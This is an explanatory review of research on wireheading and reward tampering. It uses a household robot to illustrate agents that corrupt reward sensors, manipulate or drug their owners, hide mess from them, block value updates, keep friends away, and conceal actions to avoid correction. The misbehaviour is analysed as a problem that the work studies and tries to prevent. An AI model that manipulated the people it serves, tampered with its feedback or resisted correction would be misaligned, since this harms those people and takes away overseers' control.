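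Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study this problem with reward functions $R_\theta$, where $\theta$ is the person's state of mind, which the AI's actions can change. In their example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He initially rates this at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates it at 100. If Bob's state of mind at each moment determines the score, then over any horizon longer than two steps the best policy is to show him conspiracy theories every time. If his initial state of mind determines every score, the AI leaves him alone unless he starts as a conspiracy theorist, in which case it shows him conspiracy theories forever. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing whose judgement counts. Each either risks undesirable influence or is so cautious that in many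 settings the AI may do nothing.

### More than one step

The theorem covers an agent that acts once and receives one reward. Real agents act on what they have learned, which creates new ways to manipulate the learning.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as a goal. Banking is worth 10 to a child who wants to be a banker, and medicine is worth 1 to a child who wants to be a doctor. If the child knows that the mother will say banker and the father will say doctor, the child does best by asking the mother. Armstrong and his co-authors call this way of learning a goal riggable. A household robot could rig its instructions by asking whichever family member is easiest to satisfy.

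A process is unriggable if no policy shifts the reward function that the agent expects to end up with. This is the many-step counterpart of the requirement that expected beliefs stay the same, and it is too weak. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays White or Black, and its reward function should favour its own side. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions, so that it gets its reward when the other side wins. Each function still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. But the agent now only has to lose, so against an opponent it would beat half the time, the swap raises its expected reward from 0.5 to nearly 1. In the one-step model, the swap doesn't help because the agent never gets to act on what it learns.

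Armstrong and colleagues therefore propose a stronger property. A learning process is uninfluenceable if the right reward function depends only on the environment, and the agent's actions merely reveal which one it is. For example, if the two parents always agree, asking either of them reveals an existing fact. If the robot can change its owner's standards, the designer would first have to specify which fact the robot should learn. Her wishes on the day the robot arrived would qualify, but using them would also reintroduce the problem of Bob the lifelong conspiracy theorist.

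Everitt and Hutter extend the 2016 condition to longer interactions. They separate the agent from a reward predictor, a component that learns what the human wants, and permit a policy only if the agent expects it to leave the predictor's beliefs unchanged on average. They note that this causes a problem when the agent knows more than the predictor. A robot that overhears its owner saying she likes the windows open can foresee that opening them will earn a high score and change the predictor's beliefs. The condition would then forbid the robot from opening the windows, even though doing so is honest.

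Merging the agent and the predictor into one Bayesian reasoner removes this mismatch. Such an agent cannot plan to move its own beliefs in a chosen direction, because it has already taken account of any evidence it is sure to receive, so it has no reason to corrupt its evidence to persuade itself. But it may still come to prefer a state where the evidence happens to be corrupt. If all it receives is a number, the hypotheses "she really likes this" and "the signal is wrong here" can predict the same observations.

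### When the evidence may be corrupt

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, whose co-authors include Hutter, Legg and Orseau, examine this problem directly. In their model, the world has a finite number of states. Each has a true reward $\dot r$ between 0 and 1, and a corruption function, written here as $c_s$, turns it into the observed reward:

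$$\hat r = c_s(\dot r)$$

"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" gives the example of a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward. The paper's model applies whatever the cause of the error, and it explicitly includes cases where somebody has deceived or improperly influenced the supervisor. The paper measures failure by regret, which is how much less true reward an agent gets than one that knew everything from the start.

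If there is no limit on the possible corruption, every agent does badly in the worst case. Each world has a mirror world where a state with true reward $\dot r$ has true reward $1 - \dot r$ instead, and where the corruption function makes the observed rewards identical. The agent cannot tell the two worlds apart. For example, if it observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0.8 for baking a cake, either score could be false. The agent therefore behaves the same in both worlds, and its true rewards in the two add up to exactly 1 per step. This means that the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half the largest possible worst-case regret.

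A world in which an owner's scores mean the reverse of what she wants is rather far-fetched, so Everitt and his co-authors add assumptions that favour the agent. They assume that at most $q$ states are corrupt, that high rewards are common, and that the agent can reach every state and stay there. They compare an agent that maximises observed reward with one that maximises expected true reward and uses the observed reward only as evidence of it. Both can still fail almost completely. With $n$ states that might be corrupt, there are sets of possible worlds in which both agents have an average regret of $1 - 1/n$ per step. With ten such states the regret is 0.9, and only two of them need to be corrupt.

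The second agent fails because, once it has seen every observed reward, it settles on whichever state looks best given its prior. In another world with the same observed rewards, that state is the worst, and the best state is the one with the lowest observed reward. This is a worst-case result. A robot that already suspected showers would do well if the shower were at fault, but that suspicion would come from its designer, not from the reward. Unlike AIXI, which can observe everything its objective depends on but has the wrong objective, this agent has the right objective but cannot observe it.

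**Picking at random.** An agent that has to rely on such rewards can reduce the damage by aiming a little lower. A quantilising agent, a design by the researcher Jessica Taylor, picks at random among all the states whose observed reward exceeds some threshold, instead of going to the very best one. If honest high-reward states greatly outnumber corrupt ones, it will probably pick an honest one. Under the favourable assumptions, its average regret is at most

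$$1 - \left(1 - \sqrt{q/|S|}\right)^2$$

where $|S|$ is the number of states. If 0.1 per cent of the states are corrupt, this is about 0.06.

The experiments used a small grid with one corrupt tile, which had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. One, two or four goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9, and empty tiles had 0.1. Each agent ran 100 times for a million steps. These are the average rewards with one and four goal tiles:

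| Agent | Observed, one goal | True, one goal | Observed, four goals | True, four goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, a standard reward-maximising method | 0.923 | 0.009 | 0.924 | 0.009 |
| Softmax Q-learning, which chooses more randomly | 0.671 | 0.035 | 0.657 | 0.111 |
| Quantilising, threshold 0.2 | 0.838 | 0.378 | 0.918 | 0.738 |
| Quantilising, threshold 0.8 | 0.979 | 0.049 | 0.915 | 0.765 |

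Extra goal tiles made no difference to Q-learning, which spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile. The quantilising agent did much better with four goal tiles, although its results varied a lot between runs. Its scores are about what one would expect from a uniform choice among four goal tiles and one corrupt tile, which would give a true reward of 0.72 on average and nothing in a fifth of the runs. With one goal tile and a high threshold, the agent did almost as badly as Q-learning.

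The method therefore depends on corruption being rare among the options that look best. Bridging a receiver may be rare because it takes a precise series of actions, but influencing an owner is less likely to be, since there are many ways to flatter, mislead or pressure someone. A robot that picked at random among its highest-scoring plans might often pick one that did this.

Later work replaces these assumptions with others. *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues, 2019) shows that an agent can find the best policy if corruption is sufficiently "spiky", which roughly means that corrupt rewards stand out sharply from those around them. Its algorithm identified the corrupt states in two simple grid worlds. A short circuit in the shower might well stand out like this, but an owner's standards slipping a little every week would not. *A Model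 Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021) belongs to a separate line of work, in which an adversary can alter both the rewards and the workings of the environment, but only by a bounded amount.

### Asking about the shower from the kitchen

The evidence-based agent does much better with what Everitt and colleagues call decoupled feedback, which can also concern states the agent is not in. For example, a robot standing in the kitchen can ask its owner how good it is to stand in the shower. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns the reward of a state only while it is in that state, so a corrupt state that inflates its own reward is the only source of information about itself.

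Suppose two states each have a true reward of 0 or 1, and at most one state is corrupt. An ordinary agent observes 0 in the first and 1 in the second. The true rewards could still be 0 and 0, 0 and 1, or 1 and 1. With decoupled feedback, the agent can learn about both states' rewards from each state. If it observes 0 for the first and 1 for the second in both states, those must be the true rewards, since otherwise both states would be corrupt.

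By the general theorem, the agent can learn every true reward in finite expected time if it can observe each state's reward either from a state known to be safe or from more than $2q$ states. If two rooms are corrupt, reports from five rooms are enough, because at most two can be wrong and the majority is right. Under the same conditions, the average regret of the agent that treats rewards as evidence falls to zero. So treating the reward as evidence works, provided that the agent can check one piece of evidence against another.

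Everitt and his co-authors apply this test to four sources of feedback:

| Source | What the agent can check | Likely to be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | Only the state it is in | No, unless nothing is corrupt |
| Watching a human act | States a few steps away | Often not |
| Stories about what people value | Any state that a story can describe | Yes, under fairly realistic assumptions |
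| A supervisor's careful evaluations | Any state, from a safe place such as the laboratory | Yes, under fairly realistic assumptions |

AI safety researchers had disagreed about whether an agent that learns what a human wants by watching her is safe. Some thought it was, because it uses what it sees only as evidence. In a counterexample with two states, the agent always sees the human take the same action in one of them. Either she prefers that state or the agent's sensor misreads her there, and both explanations fit everything the agent can observe. If it considers a faulty sensor less likely, it stays in that state forever, even if she wanted the other one. This example is far more contrived than the shower example, so agents of this kind may be less vulnerable in practice.

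The majority vote works because a sensor fault is limited to a particular place. Steam that disrupts the receiver in the bathroom doesn't affect it in the kitchen. But if the owner believes the bedroom is tidy because the robot hid the laundry, she will say so in the kitchen, the hall and the laboratory, and a vote across those reports can't correct her mistake. Everitt and his co-authors acknowledge that their assumption suits sensory errors, and that mistaken evaluations by people probably need a different analysis. They also leave open what happens when the agent's own actions can change the corruption, as when a robot wears down its owner's standards.

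Decoupled feedback could still help with some human problems. An owner who gives high scores only when the robot is looming over her may tell the truth about it once it is back in the laboratory, as long as she doesn't expect it to retaliate later. Other people could also provide the independent reports that other rooms cannot. If the robot has deceived at most two of five people, honest reports from the other three would outvote theirs. A capable robot might deceive three if it had a reason to, but an agent that really treats reports as evidence would have no such reason.

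Good evidence helps only if the agent draws the right conclusion from it. An ideal Bayesian does so by definition, but a trained system may not. *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (Nik Khah, 2026) gave language models a game with two buttons, one of which gave a point, and a scorekeeper who reported the results. After four rounds, the buttons might have swapped values, the scorekeeper might have started reporting the opposite of every result, or both or neither might have happened. One verified result, printed beside the scorekeeper's report for the same round, was enough to show whether the scorekeeper was honest.

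The largest model, with 72 billion parameters, identified a lying scorekeeper every time. It also called an honest one a liar in 38 per cent of cases where nothing had changed, and in 58 per cent of cases where the buttons had swapped. The second figure is less reliable because the model sometimes erred in those cases even with the answer printed in the prompt. Nik Khah tested models from 2024 and had them answer with a single letter and no written reasoning, so newer models that can reason before answering may do better. A household robot with the same bias would detect an owner's false scores but would also disregard many of the honest scores she gave after changing her mind.

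## Can a fixed utility function replace the reward?

A designer can also leave the reward out of the agent's goal. The agent then maximises a utility function, a rule written in advance that scores states of the world, so it gains nothing by faking a signal. This works for sensors if the function ignores their condition. The human owner is harder to deal with, because ignoring her would leave her no say in what the agent does. But a function that depends on her feelings or opinions gives the agent a reason to change them.

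### Scoring the world and not the signal

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* gives the simplest definition. If $B(s \mid a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads to state $s$, a utility agent picks the action with the highest value of

$$V_u(a) = \sum_s B(s \mid a)\, u(s)$$

The reward does not appear in this formula. Suppose $u$ is 1 for a tidy flat and 0 for an untidy one. A robot that considers bridging its receiver and doing no work predicts that the receiver will read 1 and the flat will be untidy, so the plan has utility 0. The paper compares this with the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, which offers people wonderful delusions but makes them useless in the real world. Unlike a reward-maximiser, a utility agent would not enter the machine.

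No agent can observe the whole state of the world, however, so it needs something else to score. In 2012 Hibbard proposed that an agent score its own learned model of the world. He got the idea from thinking about his dogs. When he can't see or hear them, he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he cares about the happiness of the dogs in this mental picture. A film on television doesn't change the picture, because he knows it is make-believe.

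Hibbard's agent looks for the single program $q$ that best explains its history, with a penalty for length, whereas AIXI keeps a mixture of all programs. The program has internal states, which might include a variable for whether the bedroom is tidy. The designer's function $u_q$ scores sequences $z$ of these internal states, and the agent averages over the sequences that fit its history $h$:

$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q)\, u_q(h, z)$$

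The history includes the agent's own actions. If the robot tapes a photograph of a tidy flat over its camera, it then sees a tidy flat, but its model also accounts for the taping, so the robot infers that the mess is still there. Hibbard points out that Ring and Orseau's self-deluding agents had utility functions that depended only on observations.

He worked through two small examples. In one, a variable keeps its value for four steps and then takes a random new one, and the agent scores a point whenever it correctly predicts the next value. It can look at the variable or use a simple delusion box to replace what it sees. If it looks, it can be certain of three values in every four and has to guess the fourth, for an average score of 0.875. If it leaves the box on, the average falls to 0.5.

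This incentive to keep looking lasts only as long as the agent needs information. Here it needs to look only once every four steps, and would lose nothing by blinding itself for the other three. In the other example, there is a 1 per cent chance of disruption at every step, so even one step of blindness slightly lowers the agent's expected utility. Hibbard accepts that an agent with an accurate model of a deterministic world would have no reason to keep observing it, but he expects the real universe never to be that predictable.

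The agent might also tamper with the utility function itself. A commenter on Heinisch's *Universal agents and utility functions*, a 2012 forum post about giving AIXI a utility function, objected that any such machine still computes a number and would do best to change how it computes it. *Embedded Agency* has a good answer to this. Suppose the programmers build the reward button into the agent, as a box sophisticated enough to penalise attempts to modify it. An agent told to get high output from the box will still try to take control of it. But the agent can instead use the current box to score the expected results of each plan. A plan to make the box always return 1 then scores badly, because the current box gives a low score to a future in which the flat is a mess. Dewey called this kind of agent an observation-utility maximiser.

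### A utility function that rewards delusion

An appendix to *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* turns Hibbard's argument into a short theorem. It splits the state $s$ into the delusion function $d$, which is whatever the reward sensor does to the signal, and the inner state $\check s$, which is everything else. If the utility depends only on the inner state, then

$$V_u(a) = \sum_{\check s} u(\check s) \sum_{d} B(\check s, d \mid a)$$

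The sum over $d$ is the total probability of reaching $\check s$, so two actions that lead to the same inner states have the same value, whatever they do to the sensor. The paper reports Hibbard's comment that his functions differ in spirit from these, but suggests that a similar argument covers both.

The gap is in the condition. The sensor is part of the world, so a function of the state of the world may depend on it. The paper's counterexample is

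$$u^{\text{RL}}(s) = d_s(u'(s))$$

where $u'$ produces the honest score and $d_s$ is what the sensor in state $s$ does to it. If the robot fixes the sensor at 1, its utility is 1 in any flat, however untidy. This is a utility agent by definition, but it behaves exactly like a reward-maximiser. A value learner that counts $u^{\text{RL}}$ among its candidate goals can never rule it out by observation, because it agrees with every reward the agent receives, faked or not.

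The theorem still holds approximately when its assumption is slightly violated. If deluding the sensor can change the utility by at most $\varepsilon$, the agent will give up at most $\varepsilon$ of real utility to exchange an accurate sensor for a deluded one. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ on a scale from 0 to 1, the robot would not abandon its work to bridge the receiver, though it might still bridge it if it lost no real utility by doing so.

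The paper suggests getting a small $\varepsilon$ by writing the state of the world as a string of bits, sliding a short window along it, scoring the contents of each window by the same rule and adding up the scores. If the string has a million bits, the receiver takes up 100 in a row and the window is 50 bits wide, tampering with the receiver can affect only 149 of the roughly one million windows. But this assumes that the designer cares about all parts of the world more or less equally, whereas the owner of a household robot mostly cares about one flat.

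In this theorem, the owner is part of the inner state, as the furniture is. If $u$ counts only tidiness, the robot has no reason to fake her approval, but it may well lock her out so that she can't make a mess. If $u$ is 1 whenever she is satisfied, the theorem's condition still holds, so the robot will leave its sensor alone, but it may drug her to make her satisfied.

### Whose values, and at what time?

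*Embedded Agency* gives a similar example, in which a drug makes people care about nothing except taking it. An agent that has correctly worked out that its goal is to satisfy human preferences could be motivated to hand out the drug, because that would make its job easier. In the paper's words, "Anything marked as the true repository of value gets hacked." On this view, designers need a stable pointer to value, meaning a way to refer to what people value without giving the agent a reason to interfere with those people.

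Hibbard's own 2001 proposal had this weakness. He suggested that an AI should learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, and use that happiness to reinforce its own behavior. He later accepted that such an AI might alter people so that they expressed more happiness.

Hibbard's remedy needs a detailed model of each person. *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, also from 2012, proposes two agents. The first only watches and learns, while many separate AI systems talk to people in its place. Hibbard proves that the first agent will report its model accurately, because its only measure of success is how well the model explains past events. The second agent acts in the world, and uses the model to simulate people rating possible futures from 0 to 1.

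Hibbard prefers this to asking people to write down their values, which they do badly. In his book, he cites experiments in which men chose between photographs of two women's faces. The researchers sometimes secretly handed them the one they had rejected, and many of the men happily explained why they had picked it.

If simulated people rate a future as they would be in that future, the agent has a reason to drug them. Hibbard therefore uses people as they were when the acting agent started, at time $m$. Let $u_{d,x}(h)$ be the rating that person $d$, as she is at time $x$, gives to a future $h$ that ends at time $t$. In simplified form, with $D$ the list of people, he replaces

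$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d \in D} u_{d,t}(h) \quad\text{with}\quad \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d \in D} u_{d,m}(h)$$

The full version gives extra weight to raising low ratings. Suppose the robot starts work on Monday and considers drugging its owner by Friday. Once drugged, she would rate her life at 1. But a simulation of her as she was on Monday explores a simulated Friday, finds herself drugged in a filthy flat, and rates that life at 0.05. Nothing the robot does after Monday can change who she was on Monday, so it gains nothing by changing her. The list of people whose ratings count is also fixed on Monday, because the robot could otherwise create new people who are easier to please.

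This deals well with drugs, threats and persuasion, but less well with deception. The simulated owner explores only a short stretch of the future, and she can miss things just as the real owner does. If she wouldn't think to look under the bed, the robot can still push the laundry there without losing anything. It therefore has a reason to create futures that would look good to the owner as she was on Monday, even if they aren't good.

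Hibbard says he cannot prove that the agent avoids all unintended behavior, but argues that it would never cause human extinction, because every sane person would rate that close to the minimum. This argument depends on an accurate model and on simulated people who notice what is happening. The plan also requires many safe, human-level AI systems to talk with people before it can begin, so it assumes much of what it is meant to achieve.

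### What if people's values change?

An agent that always uses Monday's ratings will keep following them after its owner changes her mind. Hibbard considers this a bigger risk than letting the utility function change. He asks whether we would want today's world to be run according to the prejudices of past centuries. So he wants the agent to relearn people's values at regular intervals.

But an agent that maximises its present function has a reason to stop anyone from replacing it. A commenter on Heinisch's post gives an example with two choices in a row, each between A and B. The agent's present function and the one that will replace it before the second choice are as follows:

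| Choices | Present function | Later function |
|---|---|---|
| A, then A | 10 | −1 |
| A, then B | −1 | 10 |
| B, then A | 0 | 0 |
| B, then B | 1 | 1 |

If the agent starts with A, its later self will choose B, and A followed by B is the worst outcome by the present function. An agent that foresees this starts with B and gets 1. Without the replacement it could have had 10, so preventing the replacement is worth 9 to it.

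A household robot in this position might try to disable its updates. If it noticed its owner growing fond of clutter, it might also talk her out of it before the next update, so that its later self would still keep the flat the way its present function requires. Fixing the ratings in the past removes the robot's reason to change her values, but regular updates can give it a reason to keep them from changing.

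Letting the agent count utility under whatever function it will have later doesn't help. Heinisch considers an offer of maximum utility forever in exchange for becoming a program that always takes the same action. An agent that judges everything by its final function always accepts, and one that judges each step by its function at that step accepts whenever the later gain outweighs the immediate loss.

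In 2015 Hibbard tried to keep the ratings up to date without rewarding manipulation. His self-modelling agent calculates the value of what happened after each of its past actions, adds these values to its history, and learns to predict them. It then takes the action with the highest predicted value. Hibbard designed it this way because an agent that can acquire more computing power cannot simulate in advance what it would do with that power.

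For an action at step $i$, the raters are people as they were at step $i-1$, just before the action could affect them. The agent then checks whether people at a later step $n$ would rate the same events more highly:

$$\delta(n) = V_n - V_{i-1}$$

Here $V_x$ is the value of everything from step $i$ to the present, as judged by people at step $x$. A positive $\delta$ means people have become easier to please. Hibbard gives the action a value of 0 if it fails a test on these differences, and offers three possible tests. The strictest allows no positive $\delta$ at any step, the second requires only that the average is not positive, and the third requires that a weighted sum, in which later steps count more, is not positive.

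The choice of test matters when an action annoys the owner at first but gradually wears her down. Suppose the differences over four steps are −0.1, −0.1, 0.05 and 0.05. The action fails the strict test. It also fails the weighted test, because with weights of 1, 2, 3 and 4 the sum is 0.05. But it passes the averaging test, because the unweighted sum is −0.1, so a designer who chose that test would allow the robot to wear the owner down.

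All three tests measure whether people changed, but not why. If a friend convinces the owner that clutter is homely, she may rate the past few weeks more highly, and the robot's innocent tidying then gets a value of 0. The tests also allow the robot to make her harder to please. Even if the tests scored every past action correctly, the agent would still have to generalise to actions it has never tried. Hibbard finds it hard to imagine a proof that it will do so reliably, and suggests estimating the probability of failure instead.

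A related proof in Hibbard's book shows that an agent whose utility function includes one of these tests will not choose to rewrite the function, provided that the agent maximises utility exactly and the world can affect it only through its observations. Hibbard acknowledges that the self-modelling agent breaks both conditions. The proof also covers only whether the agent keeps its goal, and a goal containing a flawed test would be equally stable.

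Updating the list of people creates another problem. Suppose two people share the flat and rate their lives at 0.9 and 0.3, for an average of 0.6. If the agent expected to drop the dead from its list, it could raise the average to 0.9 by killing the dissatisfied one. Hibbard avoids this by keeping dead people on the list with a rating of 0, so the killing would lower the average to 0.45.

### AIXI with any utility function

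Hibbard's agents differ from AIXI in several ways, including their use of a single best model. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) put a general utility function into AIXI itself. One motive is safety, since they think AIXI would arguably seek power at its creators' expense whatever form of reward it received. Their version keeps the universal mixture but replaces the sum of rewards with a function $u$ of the whole history of actions and percepts, so the percepts no longer have to contain a reward.

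They prove that a best policy exists if $u$ is continuous, which roughly means that events in the very distant future hardly affect the total utility. Without this condition, there may be no best policy. For example, suppose an agent gets a total utility of $1 - 1/t$ if it first takes a certain action at step $t$, and zero if it never takes it. The agent can always get slightly more by waiting one more step, but it gets nothing if it waits forever.

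The designer may also have to score histories that stop. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, a safe action gives a reward of 1 at each step. A risky action gives 2, but each time it has an even chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. The first reward has a weight of one half, and each later weight is half the one before. If nothing counts after the end, always playing safe is worth 1 and always taking the risk is worth 2/3. But a designer could score a history that stops as though the rewards of 2 had continued. The risky policy would then be worth 2, and the agent would be indifferent to whether the interaction ended.

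That may not be enough to build a robot that lets its owner switch it off. In AIXI's mathematics, a history ends only through the probability missing from the universal mixture, and Wyeth and Hutter caution that this missing probability may not correspond to real death. The robot might be indifferent to the end of the history in its equations and still resist being switched off, because it can model that as an ordinary event followed by poor percepts.

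The main change for wireheading is that AIXI's basic design no longer forces the agent to care about a signal. Wyeth and Hutter say that their framework covers Hibbard's proposal, whose average over model states is a function of the history. But it also covers the ordinary sum of rewards, which gives the agent AIXI's original motive to tamper. Like the reward, $u$ has the same value whether the robot's owner is contented or frightened, if the robot's history is the same in both cases. The designer still has to find a function that gives the robot no reason to manipulate its owner.

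### What the owner gives up

The owner of a reward-maximiser doesn't have to know in advance exactly what she wants, because she can look at the result and type a score. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* lists this easy control as the advantage that a utility agent lacks, because somebody must specify its utility function. Heinisch calls specifying the function strictly harder than providing rewards, since the designer has to do it ahead of time, but also strictly safer. "Strictly safer" is too strong, because a badly chosen function can be just as dangerous as a reward.

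The function also has to work on the agent's own description of the world, which may be unreadable if the agent is a neural network. In one of Hibbard's small examples, the designer's specification is "the environment variable that is not observed", and he notes that a learned model might contain no such variable, or several. A real specification might be that a man called John Smith is healthy, which would require the agent to recognise both John Smith and health. *Embedded Agency* warns that merely decent recognition of humans could lead back to wireheading. For example, a robot that identifies its owner by her outline might serve a cardboard cut-out instead of her.

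Suppose the designer writes a utility function that assigns high utility to clear floors but forgets about the cat. The robot shuts the cat out on the balcony, and the owner comes home and enters a reward of 0 on the handset. A reward-maximiser would have lost reward. The utility agent treats the 0 only as an observation, but it is a useful one because an angry owner may try to have the function changed. If the change made the robot let the cat back in, it would score lower under its current function, so it has a reason to hide what it did or keep the owner away from its program.

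The designer could add a clause requiring the robot to do whatever its owner says. The robot's utility would then depend on her words, and it could raise its score by getting her to ask for something easy. Using Monday's wishes avoids this only because she can no longer revise them. To keep any control, she needs the robot's goal to depend on something she will say or think later, and the robot will have time to influence that.

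## Can feedback be arranged so that influencing the human does not pay?

A robot has a reason to change its owner's mind only if doing so raises the total it is trying to maximise. A designer can therefore keep asking the owner for feedback but change the robot's calculation so that it gains nothing by influencing her answers. Several designs achieve this under stated assumptions, which fit a scoring program stored inside the robot much better than they fit a person, and none of the designs can distinguish manipulation from honest teaching.

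### How to read a causal influence diagram

Most of this work uses causal influence diagrams, which show what affects what. A square is a decision by the agent, a diamond is something the agent is trying to maximise, and a circle is anything else. A solid arrow means one thing affects another. A dotted arrow into a square means only that the agent knows the value of whatever the arrow comes from when it decides.

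Everitt and Hutter (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, which they revised in 2021 with Ramana Kumar and Victoria Krakovna, use the diagrams to find instrumental goals, meaning things an agent pursues only because they help it get something else. An agent may have an instrumental goal to influence $X$ if arrows lead from one of its actions to $X$, and from $X$ to its reward:

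$$\text{action} \to X \to \text{reward}$$

An agent has an incentive to influence something only if its actions can affect that thing and that thing affects its reward. The household robot can move a vase, but has no reason to if its reward doesn't depend on the vase. Rain makes the hall muddy and lowers the robot's reward, but the robot can't stop the rain. Even when the path from action to reward is complete, whether there is an incentive depends on the probabilities and rewards.

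In the special case where every path from $X$ to the reward runs through the robot's own later actions, the robot can gain from influencing $X$ only by making it more informative. For example, it might switch on the hall light to see the floor, but it would gain nothing from a light that misled it.

The conclusions depend on the diagram being correct. *Agent Incentives* (2021) gives examples in which two diagrams imply the same probabilities whatever the agent does, but only the one with the true causes shows the incentives correctly. A designer therefore can't choose between them from statistics alone.

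Suppose the household robot now contains a scoring program that turns camera images into rewards, and that the owner's evening scores train this program. Everitt and Hutter distinguish three kinds of tampering:

- **Tampering with the reward function:** the robot rewrites the scoring program so that every flat gets a 1.
- **Tampering with the feedback:** the robot gets its owner to give scores that teach the program to reward mess, or stops her from giving scores at all.
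- **Tampering with the inputs:** the robot tapes a photograph of a tidy flat over its camera.

Each kind has its own path from action to reward. Encryption or a locked case might physically block a path, but Everitt and Hutter doubt that such defences would hold against increasingly capable agents. They prefer to change the objective so that the agent has no reason to use the path.

Their running example is a grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its reward at each step is

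$$R = \theta_{\text{diamond}} \times (\text{diamonds in the area}) + \theta_{\text{rock}} \times (\text{rocks in the area})$$

The user wants diamonds and no rocks. The program has one reward parameter for each, but it starts out rewarding rocks by mistake. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects both parameters. Each parameter also has a tile that flips it between −1 and +1 when the agent steps there. An ordinary reward-maximiser sets both parameters to +1 and collects both diamonds and rocks.

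### A robot that can lower its owner's standards

In the flat, the parameter most worth changing may be in the owner's head. Suppose the robot plans ten evenings ahead. Each evening it can tidy or leave the mess. It can also spend one evening, for which it gets a score of 0, persuading its owner that clutter is homely. Her scores depend on her standards:

| Her standards | Score for a tidy flat | Score for a messy flat |
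|---|---|---|
| As they are now | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| After persuasion | 0.3 | 0.9 |

A robot that maximises the scores she gives will persuade her on the first evening and leave the mess for the other nine, because it then gets a total of 8.1, compared with 6 for tidying every evening.

*Agent Incentives* defines the incentive precisely. Take the agent's best plan, and recalculate its reward as if $X$ had the value it would have had under a different action $a$. The agent has an instrumental incentive to control $X$ if this changes the total:

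$$\mathbb{E}\big[U_{X_a}\big] \neq \mathbb{E}\big[U\big]$$

If we treat the whole ten-evening plan as one decision, the persuasion plan scores 8.1. It would score only 0.9 if the owner's standards had stayed as they were, so the robot gets the other 7.2 by changing those standards.

### Scoring the future by today's standards

One remedy is for the agent to judge every future state by the reward function it has now. Everitt and Hutter call this current-RF optimisation (RF stands for reward function), and trace it to Jürgen Schmidhuber's designs for programs that can rewrite all their own code. At step $k$, with $S_t$ the state at step $t$ and $\Theta_t$ the reward function then in force, the agent maximises

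$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_k) \quad\text{instead of}\quad \sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_t)$$

This removes the arrow from future reward functions to the rewards the agent counts today. The designer has to supply a reward function that the agent can apply to imagined futures. Hibbard applies the same idea when he uses people's values at a fixed time, but his agent doesn't switch to a new function at every step.

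The persuasion plan is worth 0.9 and tidying is worth 6 by the owner's present standards, so the robot doesn't try to change her opinions. But tomorrow it will judge by the standards she holds then, and those may change without the robot's influence. Suppose a friend is due to visit after the fifth evening and will convince her that clutter is homely. The robot could spend one of the first five evenings preventing the visit, again scoring 0 for that evening.

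What it does depends on how it predicts its own behavior after the visit. Everitt and Hutter call an agent *TI-considering* if it takes into account that its later actions will follow a different reward function, and *TI-ignoring* if it plans as though its present function will govern everything it does. (TI stands for time-inconsistency.) These are the values of the two choices by the owner's present standards:

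| Robot | Friend visits | Robot puts the friend off |
|---|---|---|
| TI-considering | 3.5 | 5.4 |
| TI-ignoring | 6.0 | 5.4 |
| TI-ignoring, if the owner makes more mess after the visit | 5.0 | 5.4 |

The TI-considering robot foresees that it will stop tidying after the visit, so it keeps the friend away. The TI-ignoring robot assumes that it will go on tidying, so it lets the friend come, but then follows the owner's new wishes. Similarly, in the grid, the TI-considering agent avoids the user and collects rocks, while the TI-ignoring agent accepts the correction and collects diamonds. The TI-considering design protects the reward function better against accidents, which may matter more in some settings. Everitt and Hutter cite analyses suggesting that Q-learning, an ordinary learning algorithm, may naturally be TI-ignoring, and that some variants of a related method, SARSA, may be TI-considering.

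The last row of the table shows what can go wrong with a human. I assume nothing new about the robot in that row, but an owner who likes clutter drops more things on the floor, so even a tidied flat scores only 0.4 by her old standards. That lower score is enough to make the TI-ignoring robot keep her friend away.

Everitt and Hutter's proofs exclude this case by assumption. The reward function must be *private*, meaning it affects the world only through the agent's actions. It must be *state-based*, meaning the reward for a future state doesn't depend on which reward function is in force by then. For TI-considering agents it must also be *uninformative*, meaning it doesn't help predict what will happen next. A person's standards can violate all three conditions, even though a number on a chip can meet them, because her standards affect how she lives, she may care what sort of person she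 becomes, and her standards help predict what she will do next.

### Leaving the owner's mind out of the calculation

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, offer a remedy that doesn't need the privacy assumption. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what would be good for it and easy to harm it on purpose. A person's political beliefs might be an example. Their agent scores an action only by the effects that don't pass through the delicate part. In simplified notation, the value of action $a$ is

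$$V(a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,U(a,\, Z_{\bar a})\,\big]$$

where $Z_{\bar a}$ is how the delicate part would have developed if the agent had taken some default action $\bar a$. The calculation removes every arrow from the robot's present and future behavior into its owner's standards, but keeps the arrows from her standards to the rest of the flat. If the designer freezes her standards at their present level, the extra mess after the friend's visit disappears from the robot's calculation. Letting the friend come is worth 6 again and putting the friend off 5.4, so the robot doesn't interfere.

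In the paper's example, an agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round gives a reward of 1 and the short way gives 10, but a person is standing on the short path, beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and collects 10. The path-specific agent calculates as if the person will stay on the path whatever it does, so it goes the long way.

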